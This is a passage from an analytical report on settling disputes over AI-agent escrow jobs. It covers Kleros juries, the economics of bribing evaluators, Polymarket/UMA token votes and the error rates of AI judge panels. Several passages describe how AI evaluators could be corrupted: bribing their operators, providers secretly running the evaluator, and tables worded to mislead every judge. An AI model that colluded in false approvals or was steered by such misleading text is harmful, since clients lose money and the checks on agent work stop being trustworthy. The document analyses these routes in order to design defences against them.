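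Ambiguous rules also caused trouble. Jurors considered 11 pictures that showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. Two got onto the list in early August, but juries rejected the other nine, and the later votes were mostly unanimous. The jurors had in effect created a precedent that made later rulings predictable, even though the only criterion in the court's written policy was whether the picture contained a doge.

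In the most damaging case, a participant called Ricky submitted a picture that nobody challenged, so no jury reviewed it at first. Ricky then revealed that it showed a cat and claimed the 50 ETH. The cooperative behind Kleros refused to pay, arguing that the animal was not clearly recognisable. Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the jurors sided with the cooperative.

lexdao, in *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, argues that they misread the rule, which required only that the animal be visible. The post also notes that the jurors held PNK and so had an interest in the project's success. A reader replied that the wording was ambiguous but agreed that the better arguments favoured paying. For the grocery job, the first failure is the more important one. A jury cannot correct a false acceptance if nobody notices it and raises a dispute.

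### Cases since then

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* reports more than 1,500 Kleros disputes between 2019 and early 2023. *Kleros DAO Analysis*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, reports a total of just over 900 by April 2026. Either the two sources count disputes differently or one is wrong. Neither gives an appeal rate. Even the higher total is small compared with the 1.77 million jobs that Virtuals reports, so Kleros has not yet shown that it could handle disputes from a busy agent market.

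Aragon Court, a rival, worked in the same way but mainly served organisations built with Aragon's software. It had settled fewer than 50 disputes by early 2023, and it is unclear whether it still hears cases. A juror court needs enough disputes to keep qualified people staked, and one that mainly serves a single group of organisations may not get them.

The second version of Kleros runs on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Its courts can use different voting and payment rules, and it offers a new form of hidden voting. *Kleros DAO Analysis* reports that the trial version launched in late 2024, and Kleros (2025) announced its hundredth case in September 2025. The contracts went to the security firm Certora for an audit that November, and Kleros (2026) reported in January 2026 that it had responded to the findings.

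Lesaege and colleagues had also planned courts in which each juror must be on a register of verified humans and gets at most one vote per case. Such a court would prevent one operator from filling a panel with AI jurors under different names, but a registered person could still ask an AI model how to vote.

### What changes with AI jurors

Much of the Kleros design assumes that jurors are people. It hides votes so that jurors cannot copy each other and must judge for themselves. But three copies of the same AI model may give the same answer without seeing each other's votes, so hiding the votes does not make these jurors independent.

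The deposit is meant to make careful work pay better than guessing. An AI model can read the evidence at little cost, which removes much of the temptation to guess. An operator can still save money by using a weaker model, and if the court usually sides with providers, that model may match the final ruling often enough to be profitable.

Unlike a human juror, a model has no money to lose, so its operator pays the penalty and can respond by choosing whichever model agrees most often with the other models.

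Kleros has tested AI models on real disputes that human jurors had already decided. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer article by Kleros' founder and two colleagues, describes the test, which used 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Two models received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result.

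Changing the model version also changed some rulings. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same ruling as Opus 4.7 in 88 of 99 cases. Ten of the other 11 rulings switched from the customer to the company, and one switched the other way. In one of those ten, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Opus 4.7 classed it as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also rated the company's defence as weak, but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

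The test measures disagreement rather than accuracy, because neither the human rulings nor the models' rulings are known to be correct. But it shows what the Kleros payment rule would reward. ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 must have disagreed in at least 11 of the 99 cases. If a Claude juror sat with two ChatGPT jurors and nobody appealed, it would lose its deposit in each of those cases, even if it was right. With the $30 fee and $60 deposit used above, its operator could earn at least $990 more over the 99 cases by switching to ChatGPT.

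## What it costs to bribe an evaluator

A provider who has invented a table of prices may find it easier to bribe the evaluator than to fool it. The size of the bribe depends on what the evaluator would lose by approving bad work.

### An evaluator with no bond

ERC-8183 lets a client name an evaluator that has posted no bond. Such an evaluator risks only the profit it expects from later jobs. Suppose its operator makes a profit of $8 per job, handles 20 jobs a month and expects another year of business. A bribe of $1,920 would make up for losing all of that business.

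In general, Sun and colleagues show that an unbonded evaluator that expects to earn *r* in future can be compensated for a false approval with a bribe of at most *r*, whatever the job is worth. A provider who would gain $1,000 from a false approval would lose money by bribing the operator above, but one who would gain $10,000 would profit. If a false approval had only a 10% chance of ending the operator's business, a $192 bribe would be enough.

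A new identity has no regular clients, so its *r* is close to zero. Its operator can abandon it after one false verdict and register another. Ratings do not reliably show which evaluators have more to lose, because fabricating a reputation under ERC-8004 costs a few cents.

### The p + epsilon argument

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) sets out an argument by the computer scientist Andrew Miller that a briber might win over a whole panel of jurors without paying anything, even though one would expect several jurors to cost more to bribe than one evaluator.

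Suppose each voter earns a reward *P* of $30 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and the right answer is to reject the table. The briber promises $31 (*P* plus a small amount, epsilon) to each voter who votes to accept it, but pays only if the majority votes to reject it.

| | You vote to reject | You vote to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote to reject | $30 | $31 |
| Most others vote to accept | $0 | $30 |

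Voting to accept pays more in both rows, so a voter who cares only about money will accept the table, even if certain that the bribe will fail. If every voter reasons this way, the majority accepts and the briber owes nothing.

This works only if voters believe the promise. Buterin suggests that a smart contract, a trusted escrow agent or the briber's own reputation could make it credible. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* implements and tests contracts that offer bribes to Ethereum's validators, who confirm its transactions. Some bribes were as low as 0.09 ETH (about $334), assuming that validators accept anything slightly above their normal reward.

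The briber also needs enough money to pay if the plan fails. Lesaege and colleagues point out that this reserve has a cost even when the bribe succeeds, because the briber cannot use the money for anything else while it is locked up. For the bribe to work, voters must also know about the offer, care only about money and fail to organise against it. Buterin accepts that altruism might keep such systems working in practice. Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has a similar weakness in theory but has survived.

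### Counter-bribes and coordinated voting

The client would lose $1,000 to a false acceptance, so it could make its own promise to jurors who vote to reject. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, analyzes such a contest, in which the winning briber pays nothing and the loser may owe money to just under half the voters. With 15 jurors and promises of $200 each, the loser could owe $1,400, more than the job is worth.

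The honest side has some advantage, because some jurors will ignore the bribes or never hear of them. Otherwise the contest favours whoever can lock up more money. A reply to the post mentions a precedent, the takeover fight in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, where both sides made offers of this kind to shareholders. But those were large companies, and a client with one grocery table is unlikely to join a bidding war.

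Jurors could also cooperate to take the briber's money. If 51% vote to reject and 49% to accept, the correct verdict stands and the 49% collect the bribe. Lesaege and colleagues cite a mixed strategy of this kind as a defence, but Buterin goes on to reject it in his post. If the bribe is large enough, each juror does better by always voting to accept, and once enough of them do so, the briber gets the verdict without paying.

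The forum reply that mentions the takeover fight also describes a version that may work better. If the court allows appeals and the winning jurors share a fixed sum, jurors can profit by forcing an appeal in the hope that the briber runs out of money.

### Larger deposits and appeals

A deposit raises the price of a bribe because the briber must promise to cover the deposit as well as the lost reward. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a version in which the minority loses more as the vote gets closer. The bribe can still work, but the briber needs much more capital.

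Appeals can raise the price further because Kleros redistributes deposits according to the final ruling. With the $30 fee and $60 deposit from the earlier example, if two of three jurors accept a bribe and a later panel reverses the decision, the third juror gains $210 by having refused or loses $60 by having accepted. The briber must promise that juror more than $270 to make accepting the better choice in every case. For a panel of *M* jurors, the briber must promise each one more than $90 × *M*.

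An ordinary bribe, paid whatever the result, is simpler to price. In *Accord*'s calculation, the briber compensates each juror in the smallest possible majority of the panel for the lost reward and deposit, or about $90 here.

| Panel | Jurors | Ordinary bribes for a majority | Conditional promise per juror | Most the briber could owe if a later panel reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 3 | $180 | $270 | $810 |
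| First appeal | 7 | $360 | $630 | $4,410 |
| Second appeal | 15 | $720 | $1,350 | $20,250 |

Ordinary bribes for all three panels would cost $1,260, so a provider who stands to gain $1,000 would lose money. Conditional promises would require more than $25,000 in reserve. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) finds similar growth in a model where a briber pays *n* nodes not to report an attack. If the penalty for silence is λ, bribery is unprofitable when the attacker's gain is below λ*n* and profitable when it is above λ*n*(*n* − 1). For five nodes and a $200 penalty, those limits are $1,000 and $4,000.

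The amounts for conditional promises assume the bribed juror expects a reversal. A smaller promise may be enough if jurors expect one another to accept and nobody to appeal. The client would also have to pay $660 in jurors' fees for the two appeals, unless outsiders funded them. If jurors expect the briber to win the last round, they have a reason to side with the briber in every earlier one. Buterin raised this objection to any system in which later rounds judge earlier ones, since a briber who pays in full to corrupt one distant round can influence all the rounds before it.

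### A token that loses value

Jurors usually own the court's token, whose price may fall after a corrupt ruling. Lesaege and colleagues argue that someone bribing the whole General Court would therefore have to offer more than half of what token holders expect to lose. If the tokens are worth $10 million in total and holders expect the price to halve, they expect to lose $5 million, so the bribe would have to exceed $2.5 million.

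Token holders may accept bribes much smaller than the losses a corrupt ruling would cause them. Suppose 1,000 people each hold $10,000 of the token. If the corrupt ruling goes through, each of them loses $5,000 however they voted, and one vote will hardly ever change the result. A holder who cares only about money may therefore accept a $100 bribe. The holders would do better if they all refused, but each has a reason to accept.

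*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) proves a similar result for people who maintain a blockchain. If no participant is large enough to stop the attack alone, everyone taking the bribe is a stable outcome, because nobody gains appreciably by refusing alone. Under the theorem, a bribe to a participant large enough to decide the outcome alone must be at least its stake plus its expected rewards. Spreading a token among many holders makes a majority harder to buy outright, but it may also make the holders cheaper to bribe.

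In any case, a false verdict on a $1,000 table is unlikely to move the price of a token.

### Hidden votes

Hiding votes until everyone has voted does little against a p + epsilon bribe, because the briber pays after the votes become public. It also does not stop ordinary bribes, because a juror can prove their vote to the briber while voting is still open, as *Accord* acknowledges.

Permanent secrecy would help more, but Lesaege and colleagues note that it is hard to achieve when jurors' pay depends on how they voted. Published totals can also reveal individual votes. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that this often happens when votes are weighted by token holdings, even with secret ballots. For example, if three jurors hold one, two and four votes, a result of 5–2 shows how each juror voted.

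A court could instead hide who the judges are. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a proposal for reversible payments on Ethereum, would tell judges only of their own selection and prevent them from proving it to anyone until all have voted. This makes bribery harder "but not impossible". The proposal publishes the judges' identities afterwards, so a briber could still promise to pay whoever turned out to have served.

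### Bonded committees drawn at random

Sun and colleagues prove a minimum price for corrupting a committee whose rules differ from those of a Kleros jury. Each evaluator posts a separate bond *b* for the job. The system draws *n* evaluators at random and pays the provider if at least *t* of them approve. An evaluator who approves bad work loses the bond with probability at least *q*, whether or not the provider gets paid.

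Each false approval therefore costs its voter at least *qb* on average, and a briber has to cover that loss. A wrongful payment needs at least *t* false approvals, so an attack costs at least *tqb* multiplied by its chance of success. If the attacker's gain is *g*, any bond above *g*/(*tq*) makes the attack unprofitable.

Suppose payment requires three of five votes, and each evaluator posts a $200 bond and has a 50% chance of losing it for a false approval. Bribing three evaluators then costs about $100 each, or $300 in total. This deters a provider who would gain $250, but one who would gain $1,000 could still make about $700. Deterring that provider would take a bond of more than $667 per evaluator.

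The chance of losing the bond matters as much as its size. If that chance were 5% instead of 50%, the three votes would cost only $30, and the bond would have to exceed $6,667. Somebody therefore has to check verdicts after payment, and the check has to produce evidence. Looking up 30 prices would be enough for the grocery table, but Sun and colleagues warn that a subjective task may leave no evidence against a false approval.

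The penalty also has to apply when the corrupt side wins. In Kleros it does not, because jurors lose deposits only if they voted against the final ruling. Bribed jurors therefore keep their deposits if the corrupt ruling survives every appeal. A penalty that applied even then would defeat the p + epsilon bribe in its original form. Evaluators who approved the table would risk their bonds even if the bribe succeeded, and the briber would pay them nothing in that case.

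The cost of bribery also depends on whether bonds are reused and who receives them when they are lost. If the same $200 bond covers ten jobs at once, an evaluator can lose it only once, so votes worth $300 might protect $10,000. If the court shares lost bonds among the other evaluators, as Kleros does with deposits, a briber who controls some of them gets part of the money back.

The proof also assumes that honest evaluators always reject bad work, but AI judges sometimes accept it. An attacker can exploit these mistakes instead of paying bribes. If using a table worded to mislead the judges costs $50 per success, the cheapest attack will still cost at most $50 after the bond is raised from $200 to $20,000.

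A larger bond also makes honest mistakes more expensive. Suppose one table in 20 is bad, a judge accepts 40% of the bad ones, and each false approval has a 50% chance of losing a $667 bond. The operator would lose an average of about $6.67 per job, so the fee would have to be at least that much. Sun and colleagues note that penalising approvals but not rejections may encourage evaluators to refuse work when in doubt. Rejections also remain cheap to buy, because they put no bond at risk. In the same committee, a client could block payment with three false rejections.

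### One owner behind several addresses

A provider that secretly runs the evaluator does not need to bribe anyone. A developer raised this problem on the discussion thread for Crapis and colleagues' draft. The evaluator marks the job Completed, the escrow pays the provider, and the records look normal. The contract can check that the two addresses differ, but not that different people control them.

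Random selection makes this harder. Another developer on the thread is testing a system that picks the evaluator from a pool of people who have staked tokens. New entrants wait about 24 hours, and a larger stake raises the chance of being picked. The client can no longer appoint itself, but a provider can still enter its own evaluator in the pool.

If the provider holds 20% of the stake, it will judge its own work in one job out of five. Even if every other evaluator rejects its invented tables, it earns an average of $200 per $1,000 job, before any penalties. If it must instead hold three seats on a committee of five, its chance of controlling the verdict falls to about 6% and its average earnings to about $58. A committee therefore protects the client better than a single random evaluator, as long as the other members are independent.

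The test system does not yet show that stakes deter anyone, because the minimum is one test token and the developer gives the tokens away. If the draw picks the provider's own address, the developers favoured drawing again a limited number of times, leaving out addresses already drawn, and then cancelling. This solves the problem only for an address the provider has openly used. They suggested that outside services could look for hidden links by scoring how independent two addresses appear to be. A shared source of funds would be a useful warning sign, but a careful owner could avoid it.

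### Whether an AI judge can be bribed

A briber can pay the person who chooses the AI evaluator's model, writes its prompt or holds the key needed to sign its verdict. Andrew Hall, arguing for AI judges in prediction markets, claims that a model cannot be bribed. That is true in a narrow sense, because the model has no money and no future earnings to protect. The bribe may also be smaller than the firm's expected earnings suggest, because an employee with access to the key risks a job and perhaps prosecution, while the firm loses the business.

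If the model and prompt are public, the client can rerun the judge to check for a false signature. But an operator who sold an approval could blame the run-to-run variation that Li measured, and so be less likely to lose a bond. Several runs that all rejected the table would be stronger evidence than one.

The contract could also require verdicts to be signed by secure hardware running the agreed program. This would prevent the operator from signing a different answer, but whoever approves the program or supplies its evidence could still take a bribe.

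AI jurors may be more responsive to bribes than human ones. Some people refuse a bribe on principle or never notice the offer, but an operator who runs many AI jurors for profit could have software look for offers and accept whichever paid best.

### Documented attempts

During the 2018 Doges on Trial pilot, some human jurors were offered p + epsilon bribes, which Lesaege and colleagues describe as part of an experiment. Kleros reported "a fair amount of resistance" to the bribes, but it was assessing its own system, and the stakes were small. By 23 October 2018, only 49 addresses had deposited tokens, and jurors had earned an average of 0.01 ETH per vote, according to Kleros. Jurors who refused a bribe in a dispute over a dog picture might still accept a larger one.

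Bribery of AI evaluators is so far only a prediction. Mao and colleagues list collusion to release escrowed money among 12 attack routes, but class it as one of the more speculative. The direct support they cite is the Virtuals documentation and the ERC-8183 draft, which describe how the systems work, not actual attacks. The developer who warned about providers posing as evaluators did not report a case either. But a client that never checks its table may not know it has been cheated, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none have occurred.

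## When large token holders decide disputes

A voter who has bet on the outcome has a reason to vote dishonestly even without a bribe. Kleros draws a few jurors for each case, so most token holders have no say in any one dispute, but other systems let every holder vote, with one vote per token. The best-documented example is Polymarket, which leaves its hardest disputes to holders of a token called UMA. Anyone can buy UMA and vote, including people who have bet on the result, and since 2025 bettors have repeatedly accused large holders of abusing this.

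### From a bonded answer to a token vote

The UMA protocol runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a bonded claim as true unless someone disputes it in time. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the platform's rules as of May 2026, a proposer submits an answer and a bond, typically $750, once the event behind a bet is over. Anyone may then dispute the answer within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, Polymarket pays the winners.

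A first dispute only opens a second round, with a new answer and a new dispute window. If someone disputes the second answer too, UMA holders decide. Both sides have 24 to 48 hours to present evidence on Discord, and voting takes about two days. The whole process lasts four to six days. The first disputed answer also goes to a vote, but that result determines only who gets the first two bonds, as OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* explains.

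The winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger can gain $375 or lose $750, so they need a better than two-in-three chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Bettors have much more to gain from a correction than bystanders, so most disputes probably come from people with a stake in the outcome.

Holders must stake their tokens to vote. According to UMA's *FAQs*, they have 24 hours to submit hashed votes and another 24 to reveal them. An answer wins only if holders vote with at least 5 million tokens in total and 65% of all staked tokens back that answer, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a guide to the voting system introduced in 2023. A vote that misses either threshold moves to the next round, and after four such failures the system may delete the question.

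### Why a wrong vote costs so little

A holder who votes for the losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to the voters on the winning side. Suppose someone has staked tokens worth $2 million and holds a bet that pays $55,000 if a false answer wins. Voting for the false answer costs them at most $2,000. Leaving aside the small rewards for correct votes, the vote is profitable if it raises the false answer's chance of winning by more than about 3.6 percentage points ($2,000 divided by $55,000).

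The penalty depends on the stake and not on the bet, so it would still be $2,000 if the bet paid $5 million. If the false answer wins, the people who voted for the true one pay the penalty.

UMA relies mainly on a different deterrent, the token's price. Its *FAQs* argue that a corrupt ruling would make the price collapse before the attackers could sell, because staked tokens stay locked for a week. For the holder in the example, a fall of 2.75% would cancel the $55,000 gain. But UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something. A defensible reading of an unclear rule is also less likely to frighten investors than an obvious lie, and bets often reach a vote because their rules are unclear.

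An attacker needs 65% of staked UMA tokens to win a vote. The *FAQs* state that the attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens, which overstates the difficulty. Before the 2023 upgrade, 18 to 20 million tokens took part in an average vote. If 20 million are staked, 13 million are enough to win, and large holders would need to buy fewer than that because they already own some.

### The Ukraine minerals market

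In March 2025, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. The two governments were negotiating but had signed nothing. Polymarket clarified that it was too early to settle the bet because there was no mutual agreement, but UMA holders settled it as "yes".

cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk article, blamed a "governance attack" by one pseudonymous account. The account had about 1.3 million UMA, which made it one of the five largest stakers, and voted "yes". Since a valid vote needs at least 5 million tokens, those tokens can have made up no more than 26% of the votes. If turnout was close to the earlier average, they made up about 7%. Other holders must therefore have supplied most of the votes for "yes".

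The evidence of a financial motive is weak. The account had started buying UMA more than a year earlier, and a holding of that size would have cost over $2 million. The biggest winner on the bet made about $55,000, and the article does not connect that bettor to the account. Nobody would spend that much just to win $55,000. But someone who already owned the tokens could have voted to make a bet win at little extra cost, and could do the same in later disputes.

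The other "yes" voters may have read the rules differently, held bets of their own or expected the large holder to win. The last possibility is a weakness of any system that penalises minority voters. A large holder who argues for an answer on Discord can make it a focal point, even though the votes are secret.

UMA supporters denied there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. CoinDesk's follow-up article, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025), referred only to suspicions of manipulation and reported that Polymarket defended the voting process. Polymarket admitted that the bet had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution;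 refuses refunds*.

Under Polymarket's rules, voters should consider its clarifications but do not have to follow them. If token holders decided an appeal over an agent's task, they could likewise disregard a client who explained halfway through the job that "price" means the price without a loyalty card.

### The Zelensky suit market

The next major dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit on 24 June in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. Most news outlets that covered the event called this a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Opponents replied that the jacket was unusually styled and that he wore no tie. They also pointed out that UMA holders had already ruled that a similar outfit in May was not a suit. The new bet also settled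 as "no".

Critics worried that large holders could secretly work with bettors to decide unclear cases in their own favour. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News before the ruling that he had seen no evidence of collusion. Afterwards he said there was "no evidence of manipulation", as quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. He was defending his own system, but nobody in either article produced evidence to contradict him.

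Voters may also have reached this result without colluding. They lose money if they disagree with the majority, and the ruling on the May outfit gave them a good idea of what the majority would choose. A mistaken first ruling can therefore decide later cases. DL News also notes that UMA has resolved thousands of disputes without incident.

Matching the addresses that voted with the addresses that bet could prove a conflict of interest, but finding no match proves little because anyone can vote from one address and bet from another.

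### Strategy's bitcoin and the Iran agreement

Two disputes in the summer of 2026 involved larger sums or clearer documents. The first concerned Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reported on 8 July that two investors had sued Polymarket for settling a bet on a bitcoin sale in May as "no". The investors argue that this was wrong because Strategy's official filing disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoin. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026), published the next day, discusses what appears to be the same lawsuit, which alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

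The investors are suing the platform that chose the oracle, not the anonymous people who voted. An escrow service that sends its appeals to token holders could face similar claims.

The second dispute was over a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the bet required a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The agreement committed both sides to 60 days of talks on a final deal, so NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) described it as temporary. That reading favours "no", so a token holder could have voted "no" without having bet on the outcome.

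The concentration of votes is better documented than any motive. Dina reports that nine holders controlled half the voting power. If that means half of the staked tokens, the nine would need another 15% to win a vote, but they could stop anyone else from winning. The seven largest could do this without the other two, since blocking takes just over 35% and they must hold at least 38.9% between them (seven-ninths of 50%). Each would lose only 0.1% of its stake per round by not voting.

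### What the reforms changed

Polymarket and UMA have changed several parts of the process since the Ukraine dispute. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new oracle contract that would let Polymarket adjust bonds and challenge windows, and restrict who may propose answers. UMA holders approved it on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

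Polymarket chooses which bets use the restricted list. An address qualifies if it has made at least five proposals in the previous six months with 95% accuracy. The list grew from 37 addresses in September 2025 to 177 in November. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August. People were betting on different events in August, so the list may not explain the whole fall. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* states that Risk Labs, which develops UMA, can change the list and its criteria at its discretion.

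Better first answers save time and keep some bets from going to a vote. They would not have changed the vote count in the Ukraine case, because anyone can still dispute an answer and the same token holders still vote.

The second version of Polymarket's contracts connects to UMA through a new contract that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026. UMA's software opens each question, and only an approved account, called a resolver, can finalise the result. Disputes still go to the token vote, but Polymarket's own contracts turn the result into payouts. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a bet directly. OpenZeppelin describes this power as a backstop for stuck bets, so it is not a regular appeal against a bad vote.

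By November 2026, Polymarket had also stopped using UMA to settle bets on whether an asset's price would go up or down. A program settles them by comparing Chainlink's time-averaged price at the start and end of the period, so there is nothing to vote on.

| Change | What it alters | Who decides after two disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted list of proposers | Who may submit an answer | UMA holders |
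| Adjustable bonds and windows | The cost and time limit of a challenge | UMA holders |
| New contract linking Polymarket and UMA | Who opens questions and finalises results | UMA holders, unless Polymarket steps in |
| Chainlink for up-or-down bets | How these bets settle | Nobody, because there are no disputes |

Token holders therefore still make the final decision on most contested bets. The only change that removes their conflict of interest applies to questions a program can answer, which were never the hard ones. Polymarket's power to step in could correct a corrupt vote, but it replaces the risk of biased voters with the risk of a biased platform. OpenZeppelin's review offers no assurance against that risk because it assumed that every approved operator acts honestly.

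### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

An attacker may be able to win a vote with borrowed tokens. Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, let its depositors vote on changes to its contracts. In April 2022 someone used flash loans to hold more than two-thirds of the votes for a single transaction and passed a proposal that emptied the project's reserves. The incident table in *Security Analysis of DeFi* lists the loss as $182 million.

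Beanstalk had a one-day delay between a proposal and the vote, which gave depositors time to notice a suspicious proposal. It needed a delay between acquiring votes and using them, or between the vote and the payment, but it had neither.

The usual remedies are a balance snapshot and a delay after the vote. A snapshot bases each person's votes on the tokens they held before the vote began, so flash-loaned tokens add no votes. The delay gives people time to withdraw their money, or to have the decision cancelled if someone has the power to cancel it.

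UMA replaced snapshots with staking, as OpenZeppelin (2022) noted in an audit of the new system. Staking also stops flash loans, since the tokens stay locked for seven days after a holder asks for them back. But holders may stake until the end of the 24 hours for submitting votes, so someone can still buy tokens after a dispute has begun and vote with them. A snapshot prevents this, but it lets a holder sell the tokens and then vote with nothing to lose. An appeal body could use both, counting only tokens that holders staked before the dispute and keeping them locked until some time after the ruling.

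Neither remedy stops an attacker who borrows tokens for longer. Someone who borrows UMA for a few weeks owes tokens, not dollars, so they can return the tokens after a corrupt ruling even if the price has fallen. The lender bears that loss, so a price drop no longer deters the voter. However, finding lenders for 13 million tokens may be hard in practice.

### Insurance claims at Kleros

A holder can also capture a court that draws its jurors at random, if the court is small enough. Unslashed sold insurance against cryptocurrency losses and used Kleros to rule on disputed claims. Investors funded the pool that paid claims, so they lost money when a claim succeeded. In the post mentioned earlier, deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts with hundreds of ETH at risk in this pool cast more than 51% of the votes in several rounds and used them to deny valid claims worth millions of dollars.

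In one case, a customer bought cover on 1 April, suffered a loss later that day and filed a claim on the 6th. The post alleges that Unslashed published a policy with a ten-day waiting period several days after the claim was filed. The linked accounts argued that the waiting period applied and voted to reject the claim. In a second case, the claimant had lost $1.6 million, and all the known linked accounts voted against the claim in both rounds held by the time of the post. A third claim succeeded after one of the accounts changed its vote in a later round.

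These allegations come from one person, who took part in the first case and admits to being biased. The writer infers common ownership from blockchain records, which can show links between addresses but may not prove who controls them. The post includes no response from Kleros. In the third case, the accounts did not oppose the claim to the end, although the claimant still depended on one of them changing sides.

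If one owner did hold most of the stake, appeals to larger panels within the same court would have made that owner more likely to control the outcome. An owner with 55% of the stake has a 57% chance of holding a majority on a three-vote panel and a 65% chance on a 15-vote panel. The claimant would have the best chance by appealing to a broader court where that owner held a smaller share. But under the General Court's policy, jurors there might defer to the earlier ruling unless they saw signs of an attack. The evidence about linked accounts would therefore matter as much as the evidence about the insurance claim.

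### Choosing an appeal body for agent work

A large token holder is unlikely to care about one $1,000 table of grocery prices. But if many jobs raise the same question, such as whether a loyalty-card discount counts as the price, a holder who also runs a provider has an interest in the outcome of an appeal between two strangers.

Before naming an appeal body, a client and provider should find out how many holders it takes to win a vote and how many to block one. Blocking matters because an ERC-8183 escrow refunds the client if nobody accepts the work before the deadline. If the escrow paid only on UMA's ruling, a client with just over 35% of the staked tokens could get a refund by blocking a decision. OpenZeppelin notes that the new Polymarket contract sets no limit on how long a question may stay open. The escrow should therefore extend its deadline during an appeal and let the original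 verdict stand if the appeal body fails to decide.

The holders of a platform's own token are a poor choice of judges, even when votes are widely spread among them, because they all have some reason to favour acceptance. A platform that reports more completed jobs looks more successful, which may raise the token's price.

Barring interested voters would be the most direct remedy, but it is hard to enforce. An appeal body can exclude the client's and provider's addresses, require voters to declare any interest, and take the stake of anyone who makes a false declaration. An interested voter can usually escape both rules by voting from an address not linked to them.

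A system can cap the amount that depends on one ruling without knowing who the voters are. If 13 million tokens are enough to win a vote and each is worth $1.50, the winning side holds about $20 million in tokens. If a corrupt ruling would cut the token price by 10%, that side would lose about $2 million, so it would profit from corrupting any ruling worth more than that to its members. The safe limit is below $2 million, because some members may bear little of the loss while collecting most of the gain.

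## What a panel of AI judges adds

An escrow could submit the grocery table to several AI judges instead of jurors or token holders, and follow the majority. If different operators run the judges, no single operator can sell the verdict. The majority also overrules a judge's occasional mistake, provided the others don't make the same one.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose five judges each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three judges are wrong at once. The chance is 0.81% for exactly three errors, 0.045% for four and 0.001% for five, so the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

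Now suppose 5% of tables contain something that misleads every judge, such as a convincing false citation. The panel gets all of those wrong, however many judges it has. It still errs on 0.9% of the rest, so its overall error rate is about 5.8%.

| Judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if 5% of tables mislead every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
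| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The first few judges help even with the shared weakness, but no number of similar judges brings the error rate below 5%.

These figures also hold only if misleading tables occur by chance. A provider who finds text that misleads the whole panel can put it in every table and get paid every time.

### What committee size can guarantee

Sun and colleagues give a general version of this argument in their Proposition 4. Let *e* be each judge's chance of error, which must be below one half, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. As ρ approaches one, the judges nearly always err together. A panel of *n* judges has an effective size of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), meaning that its share of wrong votes varies from case to case as much as it would with that many independent judges.

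In the example with misleading tables, *e* is 14.5% and ρ is 0.31. Five judges therefore count as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that above 3.2.

By the proposition, the majority's error rate is at most σ²/(σ² + (½ − *e*)²), where σ² is *e*(1 − *e*) divided by the effective size. For the five judges this bound is 31%, far above the true rate of 5.8%, because it has to hold however the errors are related. With unlimited judges it falls only to 23%.

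Sun and colleagues also construct a panel whose errors cannot be eliminated by adding judges. With probability ρ, all its judges share a single verdict, which is wrong with probability *e*. Otherwise they judge independently. They are therefore all wrong at least ρ*e* of the time, or 4.5% with the numbers above. Someone who knows only *e*, ρ and the number of judges cannot guarantee a lower error rate than that.

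Some panels do better, however. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a paper on multi-agent AI systems, points out that panels with the same correlation can have different floors. Suppose about 35% of tables are hard, each judge independently gets 41% of the hard ones wrong, and no judge errs on the rest. *e* and ρ are then the same as before. A panel of five errs on about 12% of tables, but a very large panel would hardly ever err, because each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every table.

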